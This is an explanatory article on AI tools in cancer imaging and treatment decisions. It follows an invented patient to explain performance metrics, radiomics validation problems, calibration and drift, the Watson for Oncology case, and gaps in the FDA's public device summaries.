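# AI decision support in cancer care: accountability, transparency, clinician deference and medical device regulation

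## How does imaging software come to influence a cancer treatment?

AI decision support in cancer care uses software to turn patient data, mostly scans and images of tissue, into a finding, score or recommendation for clinicians, who still make the decision. Some tools sort screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) before a radiologist opens them. Others outline organs for radiotherapy or estimate the chance that a cancer will come back after surgery. The maker, meaning the company or institution that develops a tool and places it on the market, never meets the patient, and the clinician who reads the output usually had no part in building the tool. Much of the dispute about accountability, transparency and regulation arises from that separation.

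Ruth, an invented patient, is 47, feels well and goes for a routine screening mammogram. By the time she has to decide whether to have chemotherapy a few weeks later, software will have been used in her case five times.

### From the mammogram to the biopsy

Ruth's images join a worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. Nearly all the women examined are healthy. Triage software scores each examination, and the clinic uses the score to change the order of the queue or the number of people who read each case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a device class for radiology triage tools that pass on only a priority or an alert from their analysis.

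Other products combine triage with further help. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the comparison group, the standard was two readers for every mammogram. Suppose Ruth is in the AI group and her mammogram scores 10, so two radiologists read it.

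The next step is to mark anything suspicious. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes how detection software, which regulators abbreviate to CADe, searches an image for patterns that suggest a tumour or other abnormality. On Ruth's mammogram it outlines a small dense patch in the left breast. Such a mark can change radiologists' opinions considerably. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the guidance of the European Society of Breast Imaging, show two cases from an experiment with 14 radiologists. In the first, a 71-year-old woman had cancer, and four of the 14 would have called her back when reading alone, compared with 11 when using the software. In the second, a 62-year-old woman did not have cancer, and 12 would have called her back when reading alone, compared with seven when using the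 software. These two illustrations don't indicate the average effect, but they show how far readers can differ over a single image.

Ruth's two readers call her back for an ultrasound scan, where a different kind of tool rates how suspicious the patch looks. US regulations define such software as an aid to characterising lesions that someone has already found, and leave diagnosis and patient management to the clinician using it (eCFR, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*). The rating is high and the radiologist agrees, so Ruth has a biopsy. The pathologist finds an invasive cancer that is hormone-receptor-positive, meaning hormones help it grow, and HER2-negative, meaning it lacks the excess of a protein that certain drugs target.

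Surgery and hormone-blocking drugs are the usual treatment for an early cancer of this type. The hard question is whether to add chemotherapy, because some women would relapse without it, while many others would stay well anyway and get only the side effects.

### From the MRI to a recurrence score

Before surgery Ruth has an MRI scan, and software outlines the tumour (a task called segmentation) and measures it at 22 millimetres. Most medical AI does this kind of measuring and locating. AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* reports on a classification of devices across all of medicine. Of the devices that analyse data, 65% quantify or locate features, and 12.9% perform triage.

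When Ruth has radiotherapy, her clinicians will again use outlining software, to trace her heart and lungs so that the beam can avoid them. The clearest figures on time saved come from head and neck cancer. Zafar, Vilsan and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Radiation Oncology*, cite one study in which automatic outlining took six minutes and manual outlining took three hours. In a survey of French radiation oncologists, 35% reported saving at least half of the time they had spent outlining organs. The software does worse on the treatment target than on healthy organs. To outline the target, a clinician often has to combine several kinds of scan and weigh control of the tumour against damage to surrounding tissue.

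The fifth tool makes predictions. Some products of this kind estimate whether a tumour will respond to drugs given before surgery. Ruth's combines the MRI with her pathology results and estimates a 20% chance that the cancer will come back within ten years, which it labels "high risk". In August 2025, Schiaffino and colleagues still considered MRI software like this to be research and could not recommend it for clinical use. Fourteen months later, the FDA cleared a real product of this kind, TumorSight Risk (OncLive, *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool*, 2026).

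### How an image becomes a number

Two kinds of technique produce scores like Ruth's. The older one, radiomics, computes many numerical features from a marked region of a scan and uses them to predict something about the disease. *A deep look into radiomics* describes the usual steps. First, the hospital acquires the scan with chosen settings, and software cleans it up so that scans resemble one another. Next, in a step called segmentation, an expert or a program draws the boundary of the tumour. Every later step depends on this boundary because the program computes features only from what lies inside it.

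The features include volume, roundness, average brightness and texture (roughly, how abruptly brightness changes from one point to the next). *Radiomics for Predicting the Efficacy of Immunotherapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review of 11 liver cancer studies, found a median of 2,236 features per study. Most cancer studies have far fewer patients than that, and a model with more features than patients can fit its training data almost perfectly by chance.

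So the developers have to throw most of the features away. Six of the 11 liver studies first dropped any feature that did not come out nearly the same on repeated measurement. The most common method for the next cut was LASSO, a form of regression that looks for the weights β that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + |β₃| + …)

Every nonzero weight adds to the total, so a feature that contributes little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. The developers set λ, and a larger λ removes more features. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer clinicians, that the set of remaining features can be unstable. Many features are nearly identical, and a slightly different group of patients may produce a different set.

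In the last step, a model combines the remaining features into a prediction. The simplest form, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results into a sum z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A sum of −1.39, for example, becomes a risk of 20%. Recurrence can take years, and some patients leave follow-up before anyone knows their outcome, so researchers often predict it with a Cox model, which also adds up weighted features but works with the time until recurrence.

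Deep learning does not require a hand-made list of features. Developers train a neural network with many layers on a large set of images whose outcomes they know. For each image, the network produces a score, and the training program measures the error and slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce it. This process repeats many times. Most networks for images are convolutional networks, in which small grids of weights slide across the picture and respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those patterns into more complex structures (Gurjar, Mayana and colleagues, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*). Once trained, the network takes in an image and produces a score.

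The drawback is that nobody can list what the score is based on. Wang and colleagues rate the interpretability of convolutional networks as "very low". Radiomics is easier to interpret because its features have names and its developers can publish the weights, but knowing that a texture statistic raised Ruth's score may not tell an oncologist much. In practice, the methods are often combined, with a deep network drawing the outline from which a radiomics program computes its features.

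### The tumour board

A multidisciplinary tumour board is a regular meeting at which the specialists involved in a patient's care agree on a recommendation. For breast cancer these are typically a surgeon, a radiologist, a pathologist, a medical oncologist (who gives the drugs), a radiation oncologist and a specialist nurse. The radiologist shows the scans, the pathologist describes the tumour, and the others raise the patient's general health and her stated wishes. Discussing a case may take only minutes. One of the doctors then takes the recommendation to the patient, who can accept or refuse it.

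A score usually reaches this meeting as a line in a report that the radiologist or oncologist reads out. The board considers it alongside everything else it knows about Ruth: a 22-millimetre tumour of intermediate grade, no sign of cancer in the lymph nodes, and a middling result on a test of gene activity in the tumour. Her case is borderline, so the words "high risk" can tip the discussion. The score would have changed nothing if the other findings had all pointed the same way. The board recommends chemotherapy after surgery, and Ruth accepts.

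The tool estimated how likely the cancer is to return, but not how much chemotherapy would lower that risk, which is what the board needs to know. Wang and colleagues insist on this distinction between predicting what will happen and establishing what causes it. The board has to estimate the benefit of chemotherapy from clinical trials and experience.

The recurrence score is also the most visible of the five contributions. By the time the board meets, software has influenced how many people read the mammogram and where they looked, and has supplied the 22-millimetre measurement. Unless somebody mentions the software's role, the board sees only the measurement.

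### What the performance figures mean

To judge how much weight a score deserves, the board needs some idea of how often the tool is right, and the usual figures are easy to misread. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have the disease, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

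| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cleared | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 alarms are wrong, even though "90% accurate" fairly describes the tool. The healthy group is nine times larger than the sick group, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces as many false alarms as a 90% detection rate produces correct ones. If only 1% of patients have the disease, the same tool produces nine correct alarms and 99 false ones.

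Breast screening is closer to that second case, and it works only because specificity is much higher. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that specificity in MASAI was 98.5% with and without AI, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Even so, most women who were recalled did not have cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, with AI-supported screening, 28.3% of recalls turned out to be cancer in MASAI, 33.6% in the Danish national programme and 17.9% in a large German study. All three shares were higher than without AI. Because they come from radiologists working with software, they are little evidence of how the software performs alone.

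A tool's sensitivity and specificity can be calculated only after someone chooses a decision threshold, the score at or above which a result counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, because statistics cannot settle how bad each kind of error is. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer patient who correctly receives one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (three for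 every two cancers). Ruth's score of 20% would likewise be labelled "high risk" at a threshold of 15% but not at 25%.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures only how well the software ranks patients, so it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, and found an AUC of 0.91. This means the malignant tumour had the higher score in roughly 91% of the about 200,000 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. Schiaffino and colleagues cite AUCs from 0.72 to 0.93 for MRI software that predicts how a breast tumour will respond to drugs given before surgery.

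Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients who receive a score of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have a recurrence. A tool can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.91, but a woman with an 80% risk of cancer now has a reported risk of 0.8%, and nobody would offer her the advanced operation. Calibration matters more than AUC for Ruth, because she and her oncologist are weighing the 20% itself against the harms of chemotherapy. A tool can also become less well calibrated when it moves to a new clinic.

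### Detecting and predicting

When software marks a patch on Ruth's mammogram, a radiologist can look at the patch. That may not settle the matter, as the disagreement among the 14 readers shows, but a biopsy can give an answer within days. The suspicion rating from the ultrasound scan can be checked in the same way, because it concerns whether Ruth has the disease on the day of the scan.

By contrast, a second look at the MRI cannot confirm or refute the 20% recurrence score, because no part of the image shows a cancer returning in eight years' time. Waiting does not help much either, since a 20% risk is compatible with Ruth relapsing or staying well. She also had chemotherapy, partly because of the score, so if she stays well, nobody can tell whether the drugs worked or the cancer was never going to return. Only a study that follows many patients for years can show whether such scores are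 right. On the day, her oncologist can check the input, for instance whether the outline fits the tumour and whether Ruth resembles the patients on whom the maker tested the tool.

Gurjar and colleagues describe radiology as moving from diagnosis towards prediction, and newer products fit that description. Hall (2026) reported in *Mammography News* in November that the FDA had cleared Mammo Risk, which uses a woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next three to five years. Clairity Breast makes a similar five-year estimate, and its maker keeps it out of the radiologist's reading of the image, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*.

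Ruth starts chemotherapy partly because of a number that nobody in the room could verify. If the number was wrong, who is accountable for the decision? What could her oncologist have known about the tool before relying on it? What had the regulator checked before the hospital could buy it?

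## Why can a tool that did well in its study mislead in another clinic?

The maker of a tool like Ruth's recurrence predictor tests it on patients with known outcomes before selling it. Ruth's hospital has different scanners and staff, and its patients may be older or less ill than those in the maker's study. External validation means testing a tool on patients from places or times that played no part in building it. Most radiomics research does not include this step. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026), a critical review, cites a survey that found no external validation in 81% of 149 articles from highly ranked radiology journals.

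### Scanners and outlines

The brightness values behind a radiomic feature depend on the scanner as well as the patient. A thick CT slice averages the tissue across several millimetres, so fine texture disappears. Reconstruction, the step that turns the scanner's raw measurements into a picture, can smooth or sharpen the image. Radiologists are used to these differences and allow for them, but a texture formula returns a different number for the same tissue.

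The cleanest measurements come from phantoms, which are test objects with known contents. For *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems*, researchers scanned a phantom made of 28 materials on five CT systems and computed 93 image features. When they repeated a scan on the same machine, 97.1% of the features were repeatable, but average agreement between machines was only 0.157 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A hospital that checked a tool only on its own scanner would miss this variation. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites a similar result from a study of patients with liver metastases, in which only 11% of features stayed reproducible when researchers reconstructed the same patients' scans with different doses, slice thicknesses and settings.

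The software's output also depends on where the tumour's outline is drawn. If Ruth's 22-millimetre tumour were a sphere, drawing the outline 1 millimetre further out all round would increase its measured volume by 30% and change every feature that depends on volume. Neukirch et al. (2026), in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, compared many ways of predicting the stage of a lung cancer from a scan. The choice of region made more difference than the choice of model. Software that analysed only the outlined tumour did much better than software that analysed the whole lung or the whole image, probably because stage depends heavily on tumour size.

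The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) solved part of this problem by standardising features that programs had computed in different ways under the same name. *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021) reports that 25 research groups helped standardise 169 features, and that the IBSI also published a 76-item list of what a radiomics study should report. Developers can now check their program's calculations against agreed definitions and reference values. The standard does not remove differences between scanners or between the outlines that doctors draw, and programs can still produce different values if they prepare the image differently before the calculation. Statistical corrections such as ComBat, which adjusts each hospital's feature values to make them comparable with the others, remove only some of the remaining difference.

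### The signature that tracked tumour size

Developers often keep only the stable features, but this can backfire, as it did with one of the best-known radiomics models.

Aerts, Velazquez and colleagues (2014), in *Decoding tumour phenotype by noninvasive imaging using a quantitative radiomics approach*, computed 440 features from the CT scans of 1,019 patients with lung or head-and-neck cancer. They kept one feature from each of four groups (intensity, shape, texture and wavelet), choosing features that predicted survival and were stable across repeated scans and tumour outlines. Wavelet features are measured after filtering the image. They then used a Cox model, fitted on 422 lung cancer patients, to combine the four features into a "signature".

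The signature did well in three outside groups of patients, with a C-index between 0.65 and 0.69. The C-index is similar to the AUC but used for survival data. It is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. Later studies validated the signature in three more groups. Aerts and colleagues described it as capturing heterogeneity within the tumour, and other researchers cited their paper more than a thousand times.

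Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, tested that interpretation by destroying the texture in scans of lung and head-and-neck cancers. They moved the voxels (the small blocks that make up a 3D image) to random positions but kept the tumour outline in place, which preserved the tumour's volume. They then fitted a model with the four features on the lung patients and validated it externally on the head-and-neck patients, using both the real and the shuffled scans, and compared the results with those from tumour volume alone.

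| Input | C-index |
|---|---|
| Four features, real scans, head and neck | 0.64 |
| Four features, shuffled scans, head and neck | 0.64 |
| Four features, shuffled scans, lung (training patients) | 0.60 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 |

The definition of the intensity feature, called energy, helps explain the result. Energy is the sum of the squared brightness values of all n voxels inside the outline:

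energy = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

When a tumour's volume doubles, its energy feature also about doubles, whatever its texture. The texture feature, grey level non-uniformity, had a correlation with volume of 0.97 in the lung patients and 0.99 in the head-and-neck patients. When Welch and colleagues corrected the features for volume, their prognostic value fell. Only the shape feature, which measures how compact the tumour is, was largely independent of volume and added some prognostic information beyond it.

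The selection procedure was the likely cause. Tumour volume hardly changes between two scans taken close together, and patients with large tumours tend to die sooner. A search for stable features that predict survival will therefore favour features that largely reflect volume. This also explains why the signature passed so many external validations, since large tumours carry a worse prognosis in any hospital.

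Putz and Fietkau think the verdict is somewhat too harsh. They point out that the 2014 paper had already compared the signature with volume, and that adding the signature to volume raised the C-index from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68 in the three outside groups. The re-analysis also used different software and a different group of head-and-neck patients. These are fair points, but gains of 0.01 to 0.03 suggest that most of the signature's predictive power comes from volume. Aerts was a co-author of the re-analysis, and the original team had published much of its data, which made this kind of checking possible.

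A tumour board may count the same fact twice when it uses a tool's score. Ruth's board already knows that her tumour measures 22 millimetres, and her recurrence score may mostly reflect that size. External validation cannot reveal this without comparing the model with size alone, and 44% of the 149 articles in the survey did not compare their model with anything outside radiomics.

Developers can now repeat the shuffling test with free software. bhklab's *Usage Guide* explains how to generate the shuffled scans, and its example signature has the same four features. Some new studies include their own check. In *Multiparametric MRI radiomics combined with clinical-radiologic features*, a bladder cancer study from October 2026, the researchers removed the part of each feature that volume could explain and recalculated the score.

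Later studies suggest that some models mostly reflect tumour volume, while others provide prognostic information beyond it. *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021) reports that predictions from two models with hand-made features had correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 with tumour volume. The best model that used only images had a correlation of 0.22 and predicted survival better than volume did. In *Radiomics Outperforms Conventional Tumor Volume in Prognostic Stratification Across Independent Glioma Cohorts*, a 2026 study of brain tumours, a score that the researchers had fixed in advance still predicted outcome in an outside group after they accounted for volume.

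Akbal, Schepers and colleagues (2026), in *CT radiomics showed no improvement beyond volume dynamics*, got a less encouraging result when they tried to predict which melanoma metastases would grow during immunotherapy. Only 19 of their 288 features correlated strongly with volume, so most measured something else. Even so, radiomics did no better than the change in volume between two scans, which shows that a feature can be independent of size without being useful for the decision.

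### Too many features, too few patients

If a developer tests 2,000 features that are unrelated to the outcome and accepts the usual 5% rate of false positives, about 100 will still seem to predict it. A model built from those 100 can fit the developer's patients very well but fail on new ones. This is called overfitting, and small studies are the most prone to it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overlooked and underpowered*, checked the sample sizes of 116 radiomics studies that seven leading journals published in 2023. The median training set had 150 patients. Only 12 studies had enough patients by standard formulas for prediction models, and the median shortfall was 268. The check was lenient because it counted only the features in the final model (a median of 14) and ignored the hundreds that the developers had started with.

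Testing a model on patients whom the developers have set aside should expose overfitting, unless information about those patients leaks into the training. This most often happens when developers choose the features using every patient's data and split off the test patients afterwards. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites an experiment on ten public datasets in which this mistake raised the AUC by up to 0.15. Information also leaks when developers oversample before the split. Oversampling adds copies or blends of patients with the rarer outcome, so near-duplicates of test patients end up in the training data. In one experiment, this mistake produced AUCs as high as 0.90 on random data, where there was nothing to predict.

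### Shortcuts

A model can also learn a real pattern in the data that has nothing to do with the tumour. Suppose a developer pools 100 patients from a specialist centre, where 40 relapse, with 100 from a local hospital, where 10 relapse. A network that recognises only which hospital produced the image, and gives the specialist centre's patients the higher score, has an AUC of 0.70. Within either hospital, it predicts relapse no better than chance.

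Images contain many such clues. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) cites research in which models could predict the hospital, the scanner and even the patient's race from tissue slides. *Detection of Confounders and Potential Confounders in Computed Tomography Lung Datasets* reports that the clue on CT scans can be a difference in settings that radiologists don't notice.

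Radiomics has the same weakness. In *How Robust Are Prognostic Radiomic Features?* (2026), researchers pooled data from several groups of patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, and used three techniques to select features that predicted survival. All three picked the maximum brightness of the whole MRI image, which is not specific to the tumour. The researchers suspect that it stands in for the scanner, the protocol or the group a patient came from. Agreement between selection methods is therefore weak evidence that a feature has biological meaning.

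Developers can test for a shortcut by training a model to find cancer using only the empty background of a slide. If it does well, it is using something other than the tumour. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a score, can sometimes expose a shortcut too. Developers can also remove a known distortion and check how well the tool still performs. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* did this for a kidney cancer signature that slice thickness and tumour size had both distorted. The reduced signature still separated patients with different survival.

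### Under-represented patients

A model works best for patients like those who make up most of its training data. In *Revolutionizing Oncology Through AI*, Srivastav, Singh and colleagues (2025) list the under-representation of minority groups in training data among the main obstacles to fair cancer care. They also cite work that found differences in tumour biology, drug metabolism and immune response between African American and European American patients with colorectal cancer. Where such differences exist, a model trained mostly on one group may predict poorly for the other.

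A tool's overall sensitivity can look fine even when the tool misses many cancers in a minority group. For example, a study might test a tool on 1,000 people with cancer, 900 from the majority and 100 from a minority. If the tool detects 90% of the cancers in the majority and 60% in the minority, its overall sensitivity is 87%.

Most radiomics studies are too small to detect such a gap. Among the studies that Zhong and colleagues examined, the median external test group had 71 patients. A minority that makes up a tenth of that group would have about seven people, too few to estimate sensitivity usefully. Outsiders can rarely make up for small samples by pooling data, because 91% of the 149 articles in the survey relied on private datasets.

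### When 20% means 10%

Suppose Ruth's hospital offers chemotherapy to women whose risk of recurrence is above 15%. The tool gives Ruth a risk of 20%, but at this hospital the cancer recurs in only 10% of women with that score. The hospital therefore offers chemotherapy to every woman with Ruth's score, even though their actual risk is below its threshold.

If chemotherapy prevented a third of relapses, treating 1,000 women with a true risk of 20% would prevent about 67 relapses, or one for every 15 women treated. At a true risk of 10%, it would prevent about 33, or one for every 30, with the same side effects.

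The usual cause is that relapse was more common among the maker's patients. In a logistic model, the sum z includes a constant that reflects how common the outcome was in the training data. A risk of 20% corresponds to z = −1.39 and a risk of 10% to z = −2.20, so lowering the constant by 0.81 would correct Ruth's score. If the same correction holds for everyone, a woman's true risk passes 15% only when the uncorrected tool reports about 28%, so every woman with a reported risk between 15% and 28% gets an offer that the rule doesn't support. As in the ADNEX example, the AUC doesn't reveal this error.

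The hospital can easily calculate how much to correct the tool's risk estimates once it has outcomes from its own patients. For a ten-year risk, it must either wait ten years for those outcomes or run the tool on scans taken at least ten years ago, on older machines.

Makers and researchers could at least report calibration in the patients they have. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, 59% of articles did. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites a much lower figure, 5%, for studies that predict from scans whether a throat cancer is linked to the human papillomavirus. In the melanoma study, every model was less well calibrated when the researchers moved it to the second hospital.

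### Changes within one clinic

All these problems can also arise when a tool stays in the same hospital. Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time as scanners, software, patients or treatments change. If Ruth's hospital replaces its MRI scanner, the tool is in effect working in a new clinic. Staff may not notice, because its scores arrive in the same format as before.

The evidence for this is indirect because it compares different machines rather than one hospital before and after a change. The phantom results suggest that texture features could shift a lot. Deep learning models may be affected less. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers trained a model on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol and tested it on another, the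 AUC fell by 0.05 on average.

Better treatment also causes drift. A tool that predicts ten-year recurrence has to learn from women treated at least ten years ago. If drugs have improved since then, the tool will overstate the risk for women like Ruth, even in the hospital that supplied the training data.

### Results from outside tests

AUC repeatedly falls by about 0.05 in external validation. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms across radiology, of which 70 did worse in external validation, with a median change of −0.046. *Artificial Intelligence for Non-Invasive Prediction of Molecular Signatures in Spinal Metastases*, a 2025 review of 11 studies with 2,211 patients, gives an average AUC of 0.849 in internal validation and 0.791 in external validation. Only five of the 11 studies contributed to the external validation average, so the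 difference is a rough guide.

Individual tools can lose much more. The melanoma radiomics model fell from 0.86 to 0.68, although the test at the second hospital included only 12 growing tumours and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.88. *Prediction of germline BRCA mutation using clinicopathologic, MRI semantic, and radiomics features* (2026) tested whether breast MRI could help predict which patients carried an inherited cancer mutation. At a second centre, the models that used radiomics alone had AUCs from 0.49 to 0.62, while the best model based on ordinary clinical and pathology data reached 0.73.

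A tool can lose its advantage over a simpler model in new patients, even when its own AUC remains respectable. *Advancing presurgical non-invasive spread through air spaces prediction* (2025) describes a radiomics model for early lung cancer. In the training data, its AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.775 for a clinical model. In the second of two validation groups, the radiomics model's AUC was 0.726 and the clinical model's was 0.725.

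Tools for oral cancer have held up better. *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Occult Nodal Metastasis*, a meta-analysis from July 2026, covers models that predict hidden spread of the cancer to the lymph nodes. In five external validations, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, still below the same studies' internal results. In the studies that reported this figure, 94% to 98% of the patients the models cleared had no hidden spread, partly because most patients have none to begin with. Among the patients the models flagged, the share with hidden spread ranged from 39% to 85%.

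In some areas, there are no external results to compare with the original ones. *Radiomics-Based Outcome Prediction in Transarterial Radioembolization (TARE) of Hepatic Malignancies*, an October 2026 review, covers a treatment that delivers radioactive beads to liver tumours through an artery. Some of the studies reported AUCs of 0.90 or higher, and one reached 1.00, but none used external validation. A hospital considering such a tool would have to run the first external test itself, and would know this only if the maker disclosed where the test patients came from.

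## What should clinicians and hospitals be told about a tool, and what are they told?

Transparency about medical software can mean three things. Transparency about the tool covers its purpose, how its maker tested it and where it tends to fail. Transparency about a result would explain why Ruth's recurrence score was 20% when another woman's was 8%. Transparency about use means that Ruth and her doctors know software was used in her case. In practice, information about the tool comes first, because a hospital has to choose the software before there is a score to explain.

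### What a hospital needs to know

For Ruth's recurrence tool, the hospital would want answers to these questions:

| Item | Question | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Is it for women who have not yet had surgery? | Which patients get a score |
| Training and test patients | Were they like this hospital's patients, on similar scanners? | Whether to buy it, and how much to test it locally |
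| Reference standard | How did the maker establish who had relapsed? | How far to trust the accuracy figures |
| Subgroup results | How well does it work in women under 50? | Whether to withhold the score from some patients |
| Calibration | Of the women with a score of 20%, how many relapsed? | Whether to weigh the percentage itself against the harms of chemotherapy |
| Known failures | Do certain scans or tumours spoil the score? | When to ignore it |
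| Version | Which version produced the published results? | Whether old evidence still applies after an update |
| Evidence of patient benefit | Did women do better when their doctors had the score? | Whether to let it influence treatment at all |

The reference standard is whatever the maker treated as the truth when it marked the tool's answers right or wrong, and the choice of standard can change the results a great deal. Suppose 100 women in a screening study have cancer. Radiologists find 75 of the cancers, and the other 25 are diagnosed over the next two years. The software flags 70 of the 75 and 5 of the 25. Its sensitivity is 93% (70 of 75) if the maker counts only the cancers that radiologists found, but 75% (75 of 100) if the maker also counts the later ones. For outlining software, the reference standard is usually another doctor's outline, so a high score means agreement with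 that doctor.

An oncologist in a busy clinic won't read all of this. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) reviews research on what different groups want to know about AI in cancer imaging. One paper it cites reports that clinicians often prefer signals they can use in a decision, such as the tool's confidence and the factors in the case at hand, to a full account of how the model works. The people who choose, install and check the software for the hospital need the full list most. The oncologist needs a short version that covers whom the tool is for, when to ignore it, and whether its percentages are accurate for patients like Ruth.

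### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known case of a tool giving cancer advice without its users knowing what the advice was based on. A doctor entered the details of a patient's cancer, and the program, which did not read images, sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", with supporting published literature. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries.

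In 2018 the news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents about the program's training. Much of the training used "synthetic" cases, which were invented patients whose treatments had been chosen by specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and only one or two doctors chose the treatments for each cancer type. The documents also described unsafe recommendations. In one test, an invented patient with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and the program suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. STAT did not report that the program had harmed anyone.

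The tool's ranking came largely from the preferences of a few specialists at one American hospital. A doctor who saw a ranked list with journal articles attached could easily assume that the ranking came from the articles or from the outcomes of real patients. The specialists' preferences may have been very good, but a hospital in another country needed to know whose preferences it was relying on.

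Researchers mostly tested Watson by counting how often it agreed with local doctors. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite agreement of 33% in Denmark and of 12% for stomach cancer in China. A study from Bengaluru found 93% agreement for breast cancer, but it also counted treatments that Watson listed as "for consideration". Agreement rates don't prove whether Watson was right. They can be low because practice differs between countries, as Chinese oncologists treat stomach cancer with some drugs that American ones rarely use. High agreement raises the question of what the hospital was paying for, and it cannot show whether patients lived longer.

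### What the public record contains

The US FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision on a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

| Item in the public summary | Share of 691 devices |
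|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Number of study sites | 18.4% |
| Bias assessment (results by sex, age or other subgroup) | 8.7% |
| Possible risks to health | 6.1% |
| Demographic characteristics of the participants | 4.5% |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 0.4% |

Some of these figures make disclosure look worse than it is. The FDA's list includes whole scanners and heart monitors that contain some AI, and a single sensitivity figure would make little sense for many of them. Makers may also give buyers information that isn't public. Neither point explains why more than half of the summaries lack a sample size, which every study has. The median sample size among the rest was 300.

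Of the devices cleared in 2021 or later, 19.3% had a bias assessment, compared with 2.5% of those cleared earlier. But the share with results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%, and the share with a peer-reviewed paper fell from 43.7% to 31.9%. Newer devices have had less time to appear in peer-reviewed papers, which may explain part of the last drop.

A later audit, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, covers the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024. Race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of the summaries, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Only 16.7% of the devices had a reported predetermined change control plan, in which the maker and the FDA agree in advance how the maker may update the software. Such a plan would help a hospital judge whether the evidence for one version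 still applies to the next.

Evidence that a tool benefits patients is the rarest kind of information. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Nine of the 34 reported any results by subgroup.

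The title of their paper overstates what their method can show. They found the trials through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they could easily miss a trial that began after clearance or that an independent group ran, as a Swedish team did with MASAI. They found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices, which is probably an undercount, but a hospital that relies on the same summaries will miss the other trials too.

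Other countries' records have similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 radiology products approved in Japan. For tests of the software working alone, none of the 20 had complete information on the patients' sex, age and nationality or ethnicity, and 16 had only the number of cases.

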